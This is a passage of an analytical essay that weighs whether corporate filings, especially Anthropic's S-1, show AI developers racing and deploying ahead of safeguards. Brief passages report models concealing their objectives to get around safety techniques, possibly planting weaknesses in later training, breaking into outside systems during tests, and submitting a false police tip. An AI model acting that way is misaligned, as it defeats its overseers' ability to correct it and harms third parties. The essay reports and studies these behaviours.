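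Other passages describe things that have already happened. Anthropic wrote that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Infobae reported in October 2026 that the filing puts Claude's share of the company's code contributions in September at over 90%. Anthropic warned that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the training of later models. It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

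Anthropic also conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It wrote that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Investors could compare these admissions with four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. ABC News also noted that Philadelphia police had said an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July.

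The most specific warning came in Anthropic's first amendment to its S-1, filed on November 2, a week after the S-1 became public. Anthropic added that internal estimates "indicate that we may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and reaching it could trigger additional safety rules (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

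### Rivals and the cost of slowing down

Anthropic says it would accept a slower pace if its rivals did too. Fortune (2026) reported that in June, days after the confidential submission, the company backed a pause in AI development only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier" in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic takes the same position in its S-1. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others do, but the rest of what it calls "pacing the frontier" has to apply across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists steps the company has taken voluntarily.

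This statement is close to a definition of race dynamics, and it comes from one of the competing companies. The company's position resembles that of the parents in Bursztyn's experiment, who were more willing to support a ban than to hold back alone. However, a company gives up nothing by making a conditional offer until rivals accept it, and one that simply wanted to move fast could make the same offer.

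Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If that is a fair summary, Anthropic has told investors that competing requires a step that its own risk factors list as a danger. The passages that Nolan, ABC News and Rijo quote confirm that Anthropic is automating its research and expects this to speed up, but none of them contains the claim that it will lose to rivals without recursive self-improvement. That claim is Mowshowitz's paraphrase, which is weaker evidence than the company's own words.

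Anthropic's accounts suggest that falling behind competitors may slow a developer's revenue growth. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to disappointing Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. Seasonal demand may also have contributed, and quarterly growth of 144% is hard to repeat. But if customers do switch readily to better models, a developer that delayed a model for extra safety testing would soon see its sales suffer.

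The size of a company's lead also affects how long it can pause development before a rival catches up. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, but warned that the lead could be short-lived. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behavior that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead to pause for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which would limit the pause to a few weeks.

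In early November, an outside group found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). On the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement condemning the company's "reckless race" (Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026)). But faster development alone doesn't show that Anthropic is racing, because a company whose models write most of its code would probably speed up even if it had no competitors.

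The S-1 describes a dispute in which Anthropic accepted a commercial cost. The company refused to give the US government blanket permission for lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that the company warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Competition has not overridden every limit Anthropic sets, but this limit restricts how customers use its models and would not slow the development of new ones.

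### Evidence given under liability, or protective wording?

There are good reasons to take the S-1 seriously. Liability for misstatements is stricter than in a 10-K, the safe harbor for forecasts does not apply, and SEC staff had the draft for almost five months before it became public. The warnings also do little to help sell shares. The State of AI makes this point about an Anthropic alignment lead who said publicly that there was no plan, weeks before the company was due to present itself to investors. It argues that companies pay to suppress such messages, not to engineer them. The episode also fits the S-1's statement that some of the concern comes from within the organization.

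One argument for discounting the warnings is that the same liability gives lawyers a reason to list every risk they can think of. Chakravorti, a business school dean, points out that the prospectus presents harms to the public only as possible costs to Anthropic. For example, it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills that may follow. Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which is a reason to word such statements carefully.

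A sentence written for legal protection can still be informative. The most useful distinction is between statements about what has happened and statements about what might happen. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with claims against Facebook over a risk factor that presented the misuse of user data as a possibility when it had already occurred. Lawyers who know that ruling will write "have been circumvented" if safeguards have failed, so the phrase is good evidence that they have. Anthropic's warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" is much less informative, because it would be equally true of any developer.

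Another test of a disclosure is whether a rival could copy it word for word. A rival could copy the warning about existential risk, but not the November amendment, which refers to Anthropic's own policy and internal estimates. Lawyers probably wanted the amendment included because investors would have complained if the company had crossed the threshold soon after the listing without having mentioned it. But they could only have worried about that if the company's estimates suggested this might happen. The amendment is therefore better evidence of how fast Anthropic is moving than the many pages of warnings around it.

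Disclosing these risks does not oblige Anthropic to reduce them. The nearest thing to a commitment is its status as a public benefit corporation, which requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision about that balance, and only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the requirement. A court is therefore unlikely to make directors slow down for safety, though they are allowed to.

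Outside shareholders concerned by the risk factors would have little power to act on them. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the company's board. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters, and Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The warnings did not appear to deter investors. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later it sold 980 million at $83. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the $81.3 billion offering a record. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings, but the result suggests that a developer can describe its product as a possible threat to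 humanity at little cost, which weakens the argument that only a sincere company would do so.

### Other developers' filings

Large technology companies describe AI risk in much milder terms. In its 10-K filed in 2025, Microsoft warned that AI algorithms may be flawed, that their output may be inaccurate or harmful, and that poor practices by Microsoft or others could harm people and reduce acceptance of AI. Alphabet listed harmful content, inaccuracy, discrimination and legal claims as risks. Meta warned that its AI investments might not pay off and that competitors might build AI into their products more quickly or more successfully. Most of these warnings could apply to any of the three companies, and many could apply to a company that only buys AI products, such as a bank with a chatbot.

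Google's Gemini models compete directly with Claude, so the difference in tone between Anthropic and Alphabet can hardly reflect a difference in the technology. Anthropic's founders have talked about catastrophic risk for years, and AI is the company's whole business. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, and its general warning about AI is one of many warnings. Scoring developers by how much they write about catastrophic risk would mostly measure how each company talks, and would rank Anthropic as far more dangerous than Alphabet.

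The gap is likely to persist because other developers disclose less, or disclose AI alongside other businesses. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026 but also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. OpenAI ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety as concerns grew about the pace of AI development, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). It has not published a prospectus. US rules let a company keep a draft confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting to investors, so OpenAI's risk factors may stay private until shortly before any sale. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodies such a document, with a first risk factor that mentions China and treats the collapse of civilization as acceptable in pursuit of the company's mission.

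Anthropic's first 10-K, for 2026, is due in early 2027. Researchers will then be able to see which of the S-1's warnings it kept, reworded or dropped. Their comparison should account for the safe harbor, which will cover forecasts in the 10-K that it did not cover in the S-1.

### Capital expenditure as evidence of a race

The large technology companies' cash flow statements suggest more urgency than their risk factor sections do. The table gives purchases of property and equipment from their annual reports, in billions of dollars. Meta's figures include payments on finance leases, and Microsoft's are for fiscal years ending in June.

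| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Forecast for 2026, made early that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 175–185 |
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | about 200 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 115–135 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 44 | 65 | no full-year figure |

Together the four companies spent about $141 billion in 2023 and $360 billion in 2025. The three that gave forecasts for 2026 expected to spend roughly 70% more than in 2025. Some of the money went to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and delivery vans. By June 2026 Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios.

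Executives have explained the spending partly as a way to avoid falling behind. On Alphabet's call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". A week later Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that he would rather build capacity before the company needed it than too late. Companies that reason this way will build more than they would if they were sure their rivals were holding back.

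Spending is stronger evidence of a race than wording because it is expensive. A company can copy a warning about competitors from another 10-K for free, but the $91 billion Alphabet spent on servers and buildings can no longer go to shareholders. Auditors check the total, and a wrong bet shows up later as depreciation, the yearly charge for assets that wear out or become obsolete. An executive who privately thought the race was hype would be unlikely to approve such sums year after year.

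Companies may also spend heavily just to meet demand. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that the company had been short of computing capacity for many quarters. A company with customers waiting would build data centers even if it had no rivals. To identify a race, researchers would need signs that companies pay extra for speed or build well ahead of demand.

Anthropic's third-quarter accounts contain one such sign. The company attributed its operating loss of $567 million partly to $5.0 billion of compute, or computing capacity, under short-term commitments. Compute on those terms "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year contracts, it said in the November 2 amendment. Anthropic did not publish the difference in price, but an example shows how much it could matter. If short-term compute cost 50% more, the same capacity under long contracts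 would have cost

$5.0 billion ÷ 1.5 ≈ $3.3 billion

and Anthropic would have paid about $1.7 billion for getting it sooner. Without that premium, the quarter's loss would have been a profit of about $1.1 billion. Even this does not settle the motive. Some of the capacity presumably served customers whose demand had grown faster than the company planned, and some may have trained new models, which is where a race with other developers would show up.

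Long-term commitments can add to the pressure. According to Rijo, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion by early November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, although the payments are spread over many years. Anthropic must keep increasing its revenue to meet these commitments, and it has reason to think that revenue depends on keeping its models ahead. If it paused training, it would still owe the money, though it could use the idle machines to serve customers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, is voluntary, and Anthropic can revise it.

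Spending figures cannot show whether a developer is careful, because they combine servers that train the next model with servers that test the current one for dangerous abilities. If Anthropic devoted 20% of its compute to safety research instead of 2%, its $895.4 billion total would not change. A company could also double or halve its testing time before each release and report the same capital expenditure.

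## Whether filings can show deployment running ahead of safeguards

If a bank cut the testing of a new lending model from three months to three weeks, its next 10-K would probably look the same. This is a problem for the most serious claim people base on corporate filings, that competition pushes companies to deploy AI before it is safe. The claim has three steps: rivals put a company under pressure, the pressure makes it deploy AI sooner, and deploying sooner means deploying with fewer safeguards.

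A company can feel competitive pressure without deploying AI faster, and it can deploy faster without weakening its safeguards. A retailer may fear its rivals and respond only by talking more about AI. A software company may bring a launch forward by three weeks and still run every planned test because it hired more testers.

| Link | What filings can document | What needs other data |
|---|---|---|
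| Rivals put the company under pressure | Warnings about rivals, rivals' research spending, lost sales | Managers' reasons for approving a project |
| Pressure makes it deploy sooner | Launch announcements, extra payments for speed | Planned and actual release dates, time spent on testing |
| Deploying sooner means fewer safeguards | Board oversight, AI policies, failures that matter to investors | Skipped tests, safety staff, all other incidents |

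Filings are most useful as evidence of competitive pressure. Ju, for example, calculated it from rivals' reported research spending and found that it widened the gap between how much companies talked about AI and how many AI staff they had. But that result doesn't include release dates. A company may announce in an 8-K that a product went on sale on March 1, but it will rarely disclose there that it had planned to wait until June. Anthropic's S-1 shows that the company paid extra to get computing capacity quickly, which is evidence that it was in a hurry, but not that it shortened testing.

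### A model in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the theory behind the chain by modeling several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

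A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. The model then has a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. With n teams, each one chooses

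s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

The formula comes from weighing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by about ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also raises the chance of disaster if the team wins. The team wins 1 time in n, so the expected loss is ε ÷ n. In equilibrium the gain and loss are equal, and solving for s gives the formula.

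With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 1 ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Complete safety would be better for both, because each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9 ≈ 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where each expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what complete safety would give. They stop there because a team that cut further, to 0.4, would expect slightly less, 0.595 × 0.4 ≈ 0.24.

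If the teams minded losing only half as much (e = 0.5), both would choose complete safety. With e back at 1, adding a third team would raise the chance of disaster to 67%, as would letting the two original teams learn each other's capabilities. A rule forcing developers to publish how advanced their models are could therefore make a race more dangerous.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, only the winner's safety matters, all teams dislike losing equally, and precautions bring no benefit except a lower risk of disaster. These assumptions fit frontier developers better than companies that buy AI. If an insurer launches a claims chatbot six months after its rival, it loses some customers at most, and it can withdraw a chatbot that fails. Even within the model, adding teams makes a disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and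 capability matters much more than risk-taking.

The model shows how pressure could reduce safety, but researchers cannot use it to infer from a 10-K that this has happened, because no company reports a number for s or e. The closest substitutes are companies' disclosures about their safeguards.

### How many companies describe oversight

Companies describe their AI oversight in 10-Ks and in proxy statements, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers 3,048 US companies in the S&P 500 and the broader Russell 3000 index. Wenger (2026) reviewed the S&P 100's proxy statements for Glass Lewis in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*. Both ISS and Glass Lewis advise investors on how to vote. The accounting firm EY examined the disclosures of 80 Fortune 100 companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive and Morrison's *Cybersecurity & AI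 Disclosure Practices & Trends* (2025).

| Companies | Board oversight of AI | AI policy | Director with AI skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,048 US companies, January 2026 (ISS) | 8% | 9% | 16% |
| S&P 100, 2025 (Wenger) | 54% | 45% | not given |
| 80 of the Fortune 100, 2025 (Cybersecurity Dive, Morrison) | 48% | not given | 35% |

The largest companies disclose far more than the rest, and their disclosures have changed quickly. In EY's 2024 count, only 16% of the Fortune 100 cited AI as a subject of board oversight. Disclosures in the S&P 100 are still patchy. Only 28% of the companies described both oversight and a policy, and 29% described neither.

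More companies report using AI than report overseeing it. Yu and colleagues' scores imply that 67% of S&P 500 companies described AI in particular products or processes in 2025, while about half of the very largest companies described board oversight. In the wider market, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* found that nearly 25% of companies mentioned AI in the business section of their 10-Ks for 2024, about three times the 8% in the ISS data, although the two sets of companies differ.

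ISS concludes that deployment is outpacing governance, but it measures oversight from companies' public disclosures and AI use from a survey, in which 78% of organizations worldwide said they used AI in 2024. Surveys also show far more governance than disclosures do. In the *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), 98% of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion said their company had a formal AI governance policy. Company size explains some of the difference from the 9% in the ISS data, but even in the S&P 100 only 45% disclosed a policy. Most large companies that don't disclose a policy therefore probably have one.

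Disclosing a safeguard also gives little evidence of how well it works. Wenger reports that Meta assigns AI oversight to its privacy and product compliance committee, Citigroup to its technology committee, and Lockheed Martin to the full board and three committees. The passages Wenger quotes name the committees and their subjects, but none includes how long a test lasted or an example of a launch that a committee delayed.

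*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* also examines 444 sentences about AI risk from the 10-Ks of 50 companies. It found few details on reducing the risks and a lot of boilerplate. In one of the more specific passages, Cognizant, an IT services company, wrote that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias takes significant investment and could reduce its profit margins. This confirms that safeguards cost money, as the racing model assumes, but doesn't establish whether Cognizant tests less when its rivals speed up. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, although the sample included Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta.

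### Incidents and bypassed controls

If companies were deploying AI too early, some of the failures should appear in 8-Ks. Strauss and colleagues found that safety and guardrails rarely feature in the 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks they collected from November 2022 to September 2025. They had a language model classify the tone of the 7,440 with enough text, and it rated 18.4% as negative. A negative filing might report a canceled contract or poor results rather than an AI failure. Most of the filings used Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events, because Form 8-K has no item for AI.

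Companies report many more incidents when asked in private. In the EY survey, 36% of respondents said their organization had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. The question may have gone only to the 91% that were testing or using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), but either way the figure implies about 70 companies. Most of these incidents probably never led to an 8-K, which would not necessarily break any rule. An executive may call a loss "material" in a survey when it is far too small to matter to investors in a billion-dollar company.

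The same survey comes closest to linking speed with weaker safeguards. It found that 47% had bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. About half of the companies with agents had not updated their governance to cover them, and 26% of all respondents said they could not detect unauthorized agents in their systems. EY (2026) concludes that companies' controls are not keeping pace with deployment.

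The 47% figure is good evidence that deadlines sometimes override controls at large companies, but much weaker evidence that rivals are responsible, because a deadline can come from a customer contract, a budget year or an impatient executive. The phrase "at some point" also covers both a company that skipped one review out of 200 and a company that skips most of them. EY sells advice on AI risk, which gives it a reason to highlight the problem.

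Skipping a review can leave problems undetected. Among organizations that conduct formal assurance reviews of deployments, 92% said the reviews had found problems, and the findings changed decisions about deployment. The 92% is a share of organizations, not of reviews, so most individual reviews may still have found nothing.

Other surveys suggest that responsibility for AI is often unclear. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports that between 15% and 19% of security chiefs, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable for AI. Morrison (2026), in *AI Governance*, describes a survey of 130 executives by the Conference Board, a business research group, which found that many companies had adopted AI principles but put them into practice unevenly. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 39% of directors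 who wanted to replace a colleague gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% a year earlier. Unclear responsibility could come from haste, but it is also normal when a technology is new.

*When AI Disclosure Intensifies* (2026), a study of 53 large US companies from 2020 to 2024, finds a pattern that could fit deployment running ahead of controls. As a company's AI mentions rose from a low to a moderate level, its 10-K referred more often to weak internal controls, corrected accounts and regulatory investigations. At higher levels, these references declined. Perhaps companies' controls fell behind during early deployment and then caught up. But the references mostly concern financial reporting, so a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice would hardly affect them. The study also measures AI mentions by counting keywords, including broader terms for automated systems.

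### Caution, legal advice and customers who want safety

Companies may disclose more AI risks because they are being more careful, so the growth in disclosure isn't necessarily a sign that AI is getting out of control. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports a Conference Board finding that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. When a board gives a committee responsibility for AI, the committee will probably ask managers for a list of risks, which the lawyers will then add to the 10-K. Disclosure of oversight tripled at the Fortune 100 while these warnings were spreading, which fits this explanation better than recklessness alone.

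Legal advice probably explains a large part of the growth too. In the 10-Ks for 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business section, while only 7% did the reverse, as we would expect if lawyers were trying to avoid lawsuits. Regulation also lengthens these disclosures. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, warned that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act could bring compliance burdens and penalties. Earlier research found that companies wrote more about cybersecurity risks after the SEC issued guidance on them, whether or not their systems had become less secure.

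Competition can also reward safety. EY's AI Pulse survey (2026) found that senior US leaders would accept higher costs and slower rollouts to protect their data and control autonomous systems. A supplier to such customers gains from longer testing if it can prove the results. The racing model omits this benefit because precautions in it only slow a team down.

The strength of this effect depends on whether customers can judge safety. A bank can demand test results before it buys a fraud system, while someone downloading a free chatbot usually can't. Leaders can also state a preference more easily than they can act on it. Executives may sincerely prefer a slower rollout and still approve an exception when a deadline arrives, so this survey is compatible with the 47% who reported bypassing governance.

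### A test based on release dates

To test whether competition pushes deployment ahead of safeguards, researchers could check whether companies shorten the time between testing and release after a rival's launch. For each AI product, they would need the date safety testing began, the planned and actual release dates, the list of planned tests, and a record of which tests the company ran. Companies hold most of this information, and outside evaluators know when a developer gave them access to a model.

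A simple comparison of testing times before and after the rival's launch would mislead, because testing may be getting faster everywhere. The study should therefore compare products that compete with the rival's new product with products that don't. Suppose that a developer's chat models normally spend 60 days in testing, as do its models for weather forecasting. After a rival launches a better chat model, testing falls to 40 days for the chat models and 55 for the weather models. The estimated effect of the launch is

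(40 − 60) − (55 − 60) = −15 days

because the five-day fall in weather testing probably reflects better tools.

A shorter testing period would support the claim that pressure speeds up deployment, but would not by itself show that pressure weakens safeguards. To test that, the researchers would check whether the developer dropped planned tests, released the model with known problems or had more incidents in the following six months. If the developer ran the same tests in 40 days by using more computers, and incidents did not rise, the evidence would not support the claim that pressure weakened safeguards.

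The design has weaknesses. Developers often hear about a rival's product before it comes out and may start hurrying early, so researchers would have to look for changes in the weeks before the launch. Some developers might instead delay their own model to improve it, lengthening the time to release. The sample would also be small, since five developers with four major releases a year each would produce only 60 releases in three years. Ordinary differences between models could easily hide a 15-day effect.

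Companies that use AI would provide a larger sample. Many keep records of when a project entered review and when it went live, and researchers could compare the time between these dates before and after a direct competitor announced a similar tool. A survey could also ask whether a competitor's move was the reason for the deadline, which EY's published results do not show. Filings would help identify each company's competitors and the affected business's revenue, but the dates would have to come from inside the companies.

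### Proposals to require more disclosure

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to require part of this information, and they base their proposal on its 2023 cybersecurity rule. Under that rule, a company reports a material cyberattack on Form 8-K (Item 1.05) and describes each year in its 10-K how it manages cyber risks (Item 106). The researchers propose that the SEC first issue guidance on which AI events and risks are material, then adopt the same two requirements for AI.

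The new 10-K section would cover where a company uses AI, who oversees it, how the company tests and monitors its systems, and what it does when something goes wrong. It would also list critical dependencies, such as reliance on a single outside model provider. Standard digital tags would let researchers compare thousands of companies without guessing from keywords.

The 8-K item would apply when an AI system has a meaningful effect on the business, such as when a model misprices loans, an outage interrupts service, or a product suddenly loses an outside model it needs. A new version of a model would not trigger a report by itself.

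Dated incident reports would help researchers check whether failures follow hurried launches, which they can't do from filings today. The proposal would still miss a lot. An error that costs $20 million could be material for a small lender and immaterial for Microsoft, and harm to outsiders may cost a company nothing. Companies could describe how they test without saying how long they spend on it, and lawyers might turn the new section into boilerplate. The rules also wouldn't cover OpenAI while it remains private. Strauss and colleagues therefore want to reverse parts of the 2012 JOBS Act, which made it easier for companies with many investors to stay private.

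The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which cannot make rules, voted for a milder version on December 4, 2025. Citing a "lack of consistency" in current disclosures, it recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe any board oversight of it, and report any material effects of deploying it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its draft would have added these disclosures to existing disclosure items (*SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, 2025). The recommendations do not include an incident report.

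SEC Chair Atkins, who had already rejected the idea, warned in a March 2026 speech that disclosure with no clear limit can bury what investors need to know, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. This objection has some force, since many 10-Ks already contain generic AI warnings. It is weaker against an incident report, which would describe a specific event and give its date.

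Atkins also criticizes rules that pressure companies into adopting particular governance practices, which he calls "regulation by shaming", according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). Supporters of AI disclosure would probably see some of that pressure as a benefit, because a company that has to describe how it tests its AI has a reason to test it. The disagreement is partly about whether securities law should only inform investors or also change how companies behave.

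Business groups also object to the cybersecurity rule on which the proposal is modeled. In April 2026, five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to rescind or narrow both cybersecurity items, arguing that Item 106 gives one risk more weight than others (LexBlog). Strauss and colleagues think the cyber rule made reports faster and easier to compare, but *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* notes that researchers still dispute whether SEC guidance improves the quality of disclosure or only its length. The racing model suggests another objection, which is that a frontier developer's detailed account of its AI strategy could reveal to rivals how advanced it is. A rule would therefore be safer if it required disclosure of controls and incidents but not technical progress.

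SEC policy has since moved further from such requirements. According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026), the agency proposed in May 2026 to rescind its climate disclosure rule, which Strauss and colleagues had cited as a precedent for AI. In September the SEC (2026) proposed rescinding the rule on shareholder proposals, which investors have used to ask companies about AI. Nine of the 29 technology-related proposals in Wenger's 2025 data concerned companies' use of AI.

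The plan to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly would make event reports more important, because a company could otherwise wait months to describe a failure. Strauss and colleagues argue that if quarterly reporting ends, companies should give investors stronger event reporting in return. The Investor Advisory Committee opposed the plan in a draft recommendation in May, according to freewritings.law's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Issues Draft Recommendation* (2026).

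As of early December 2026, the SEC can act against a company that misleads investors about its safeguards, but no SEC rule requires a company to report how long it tested a system before release.
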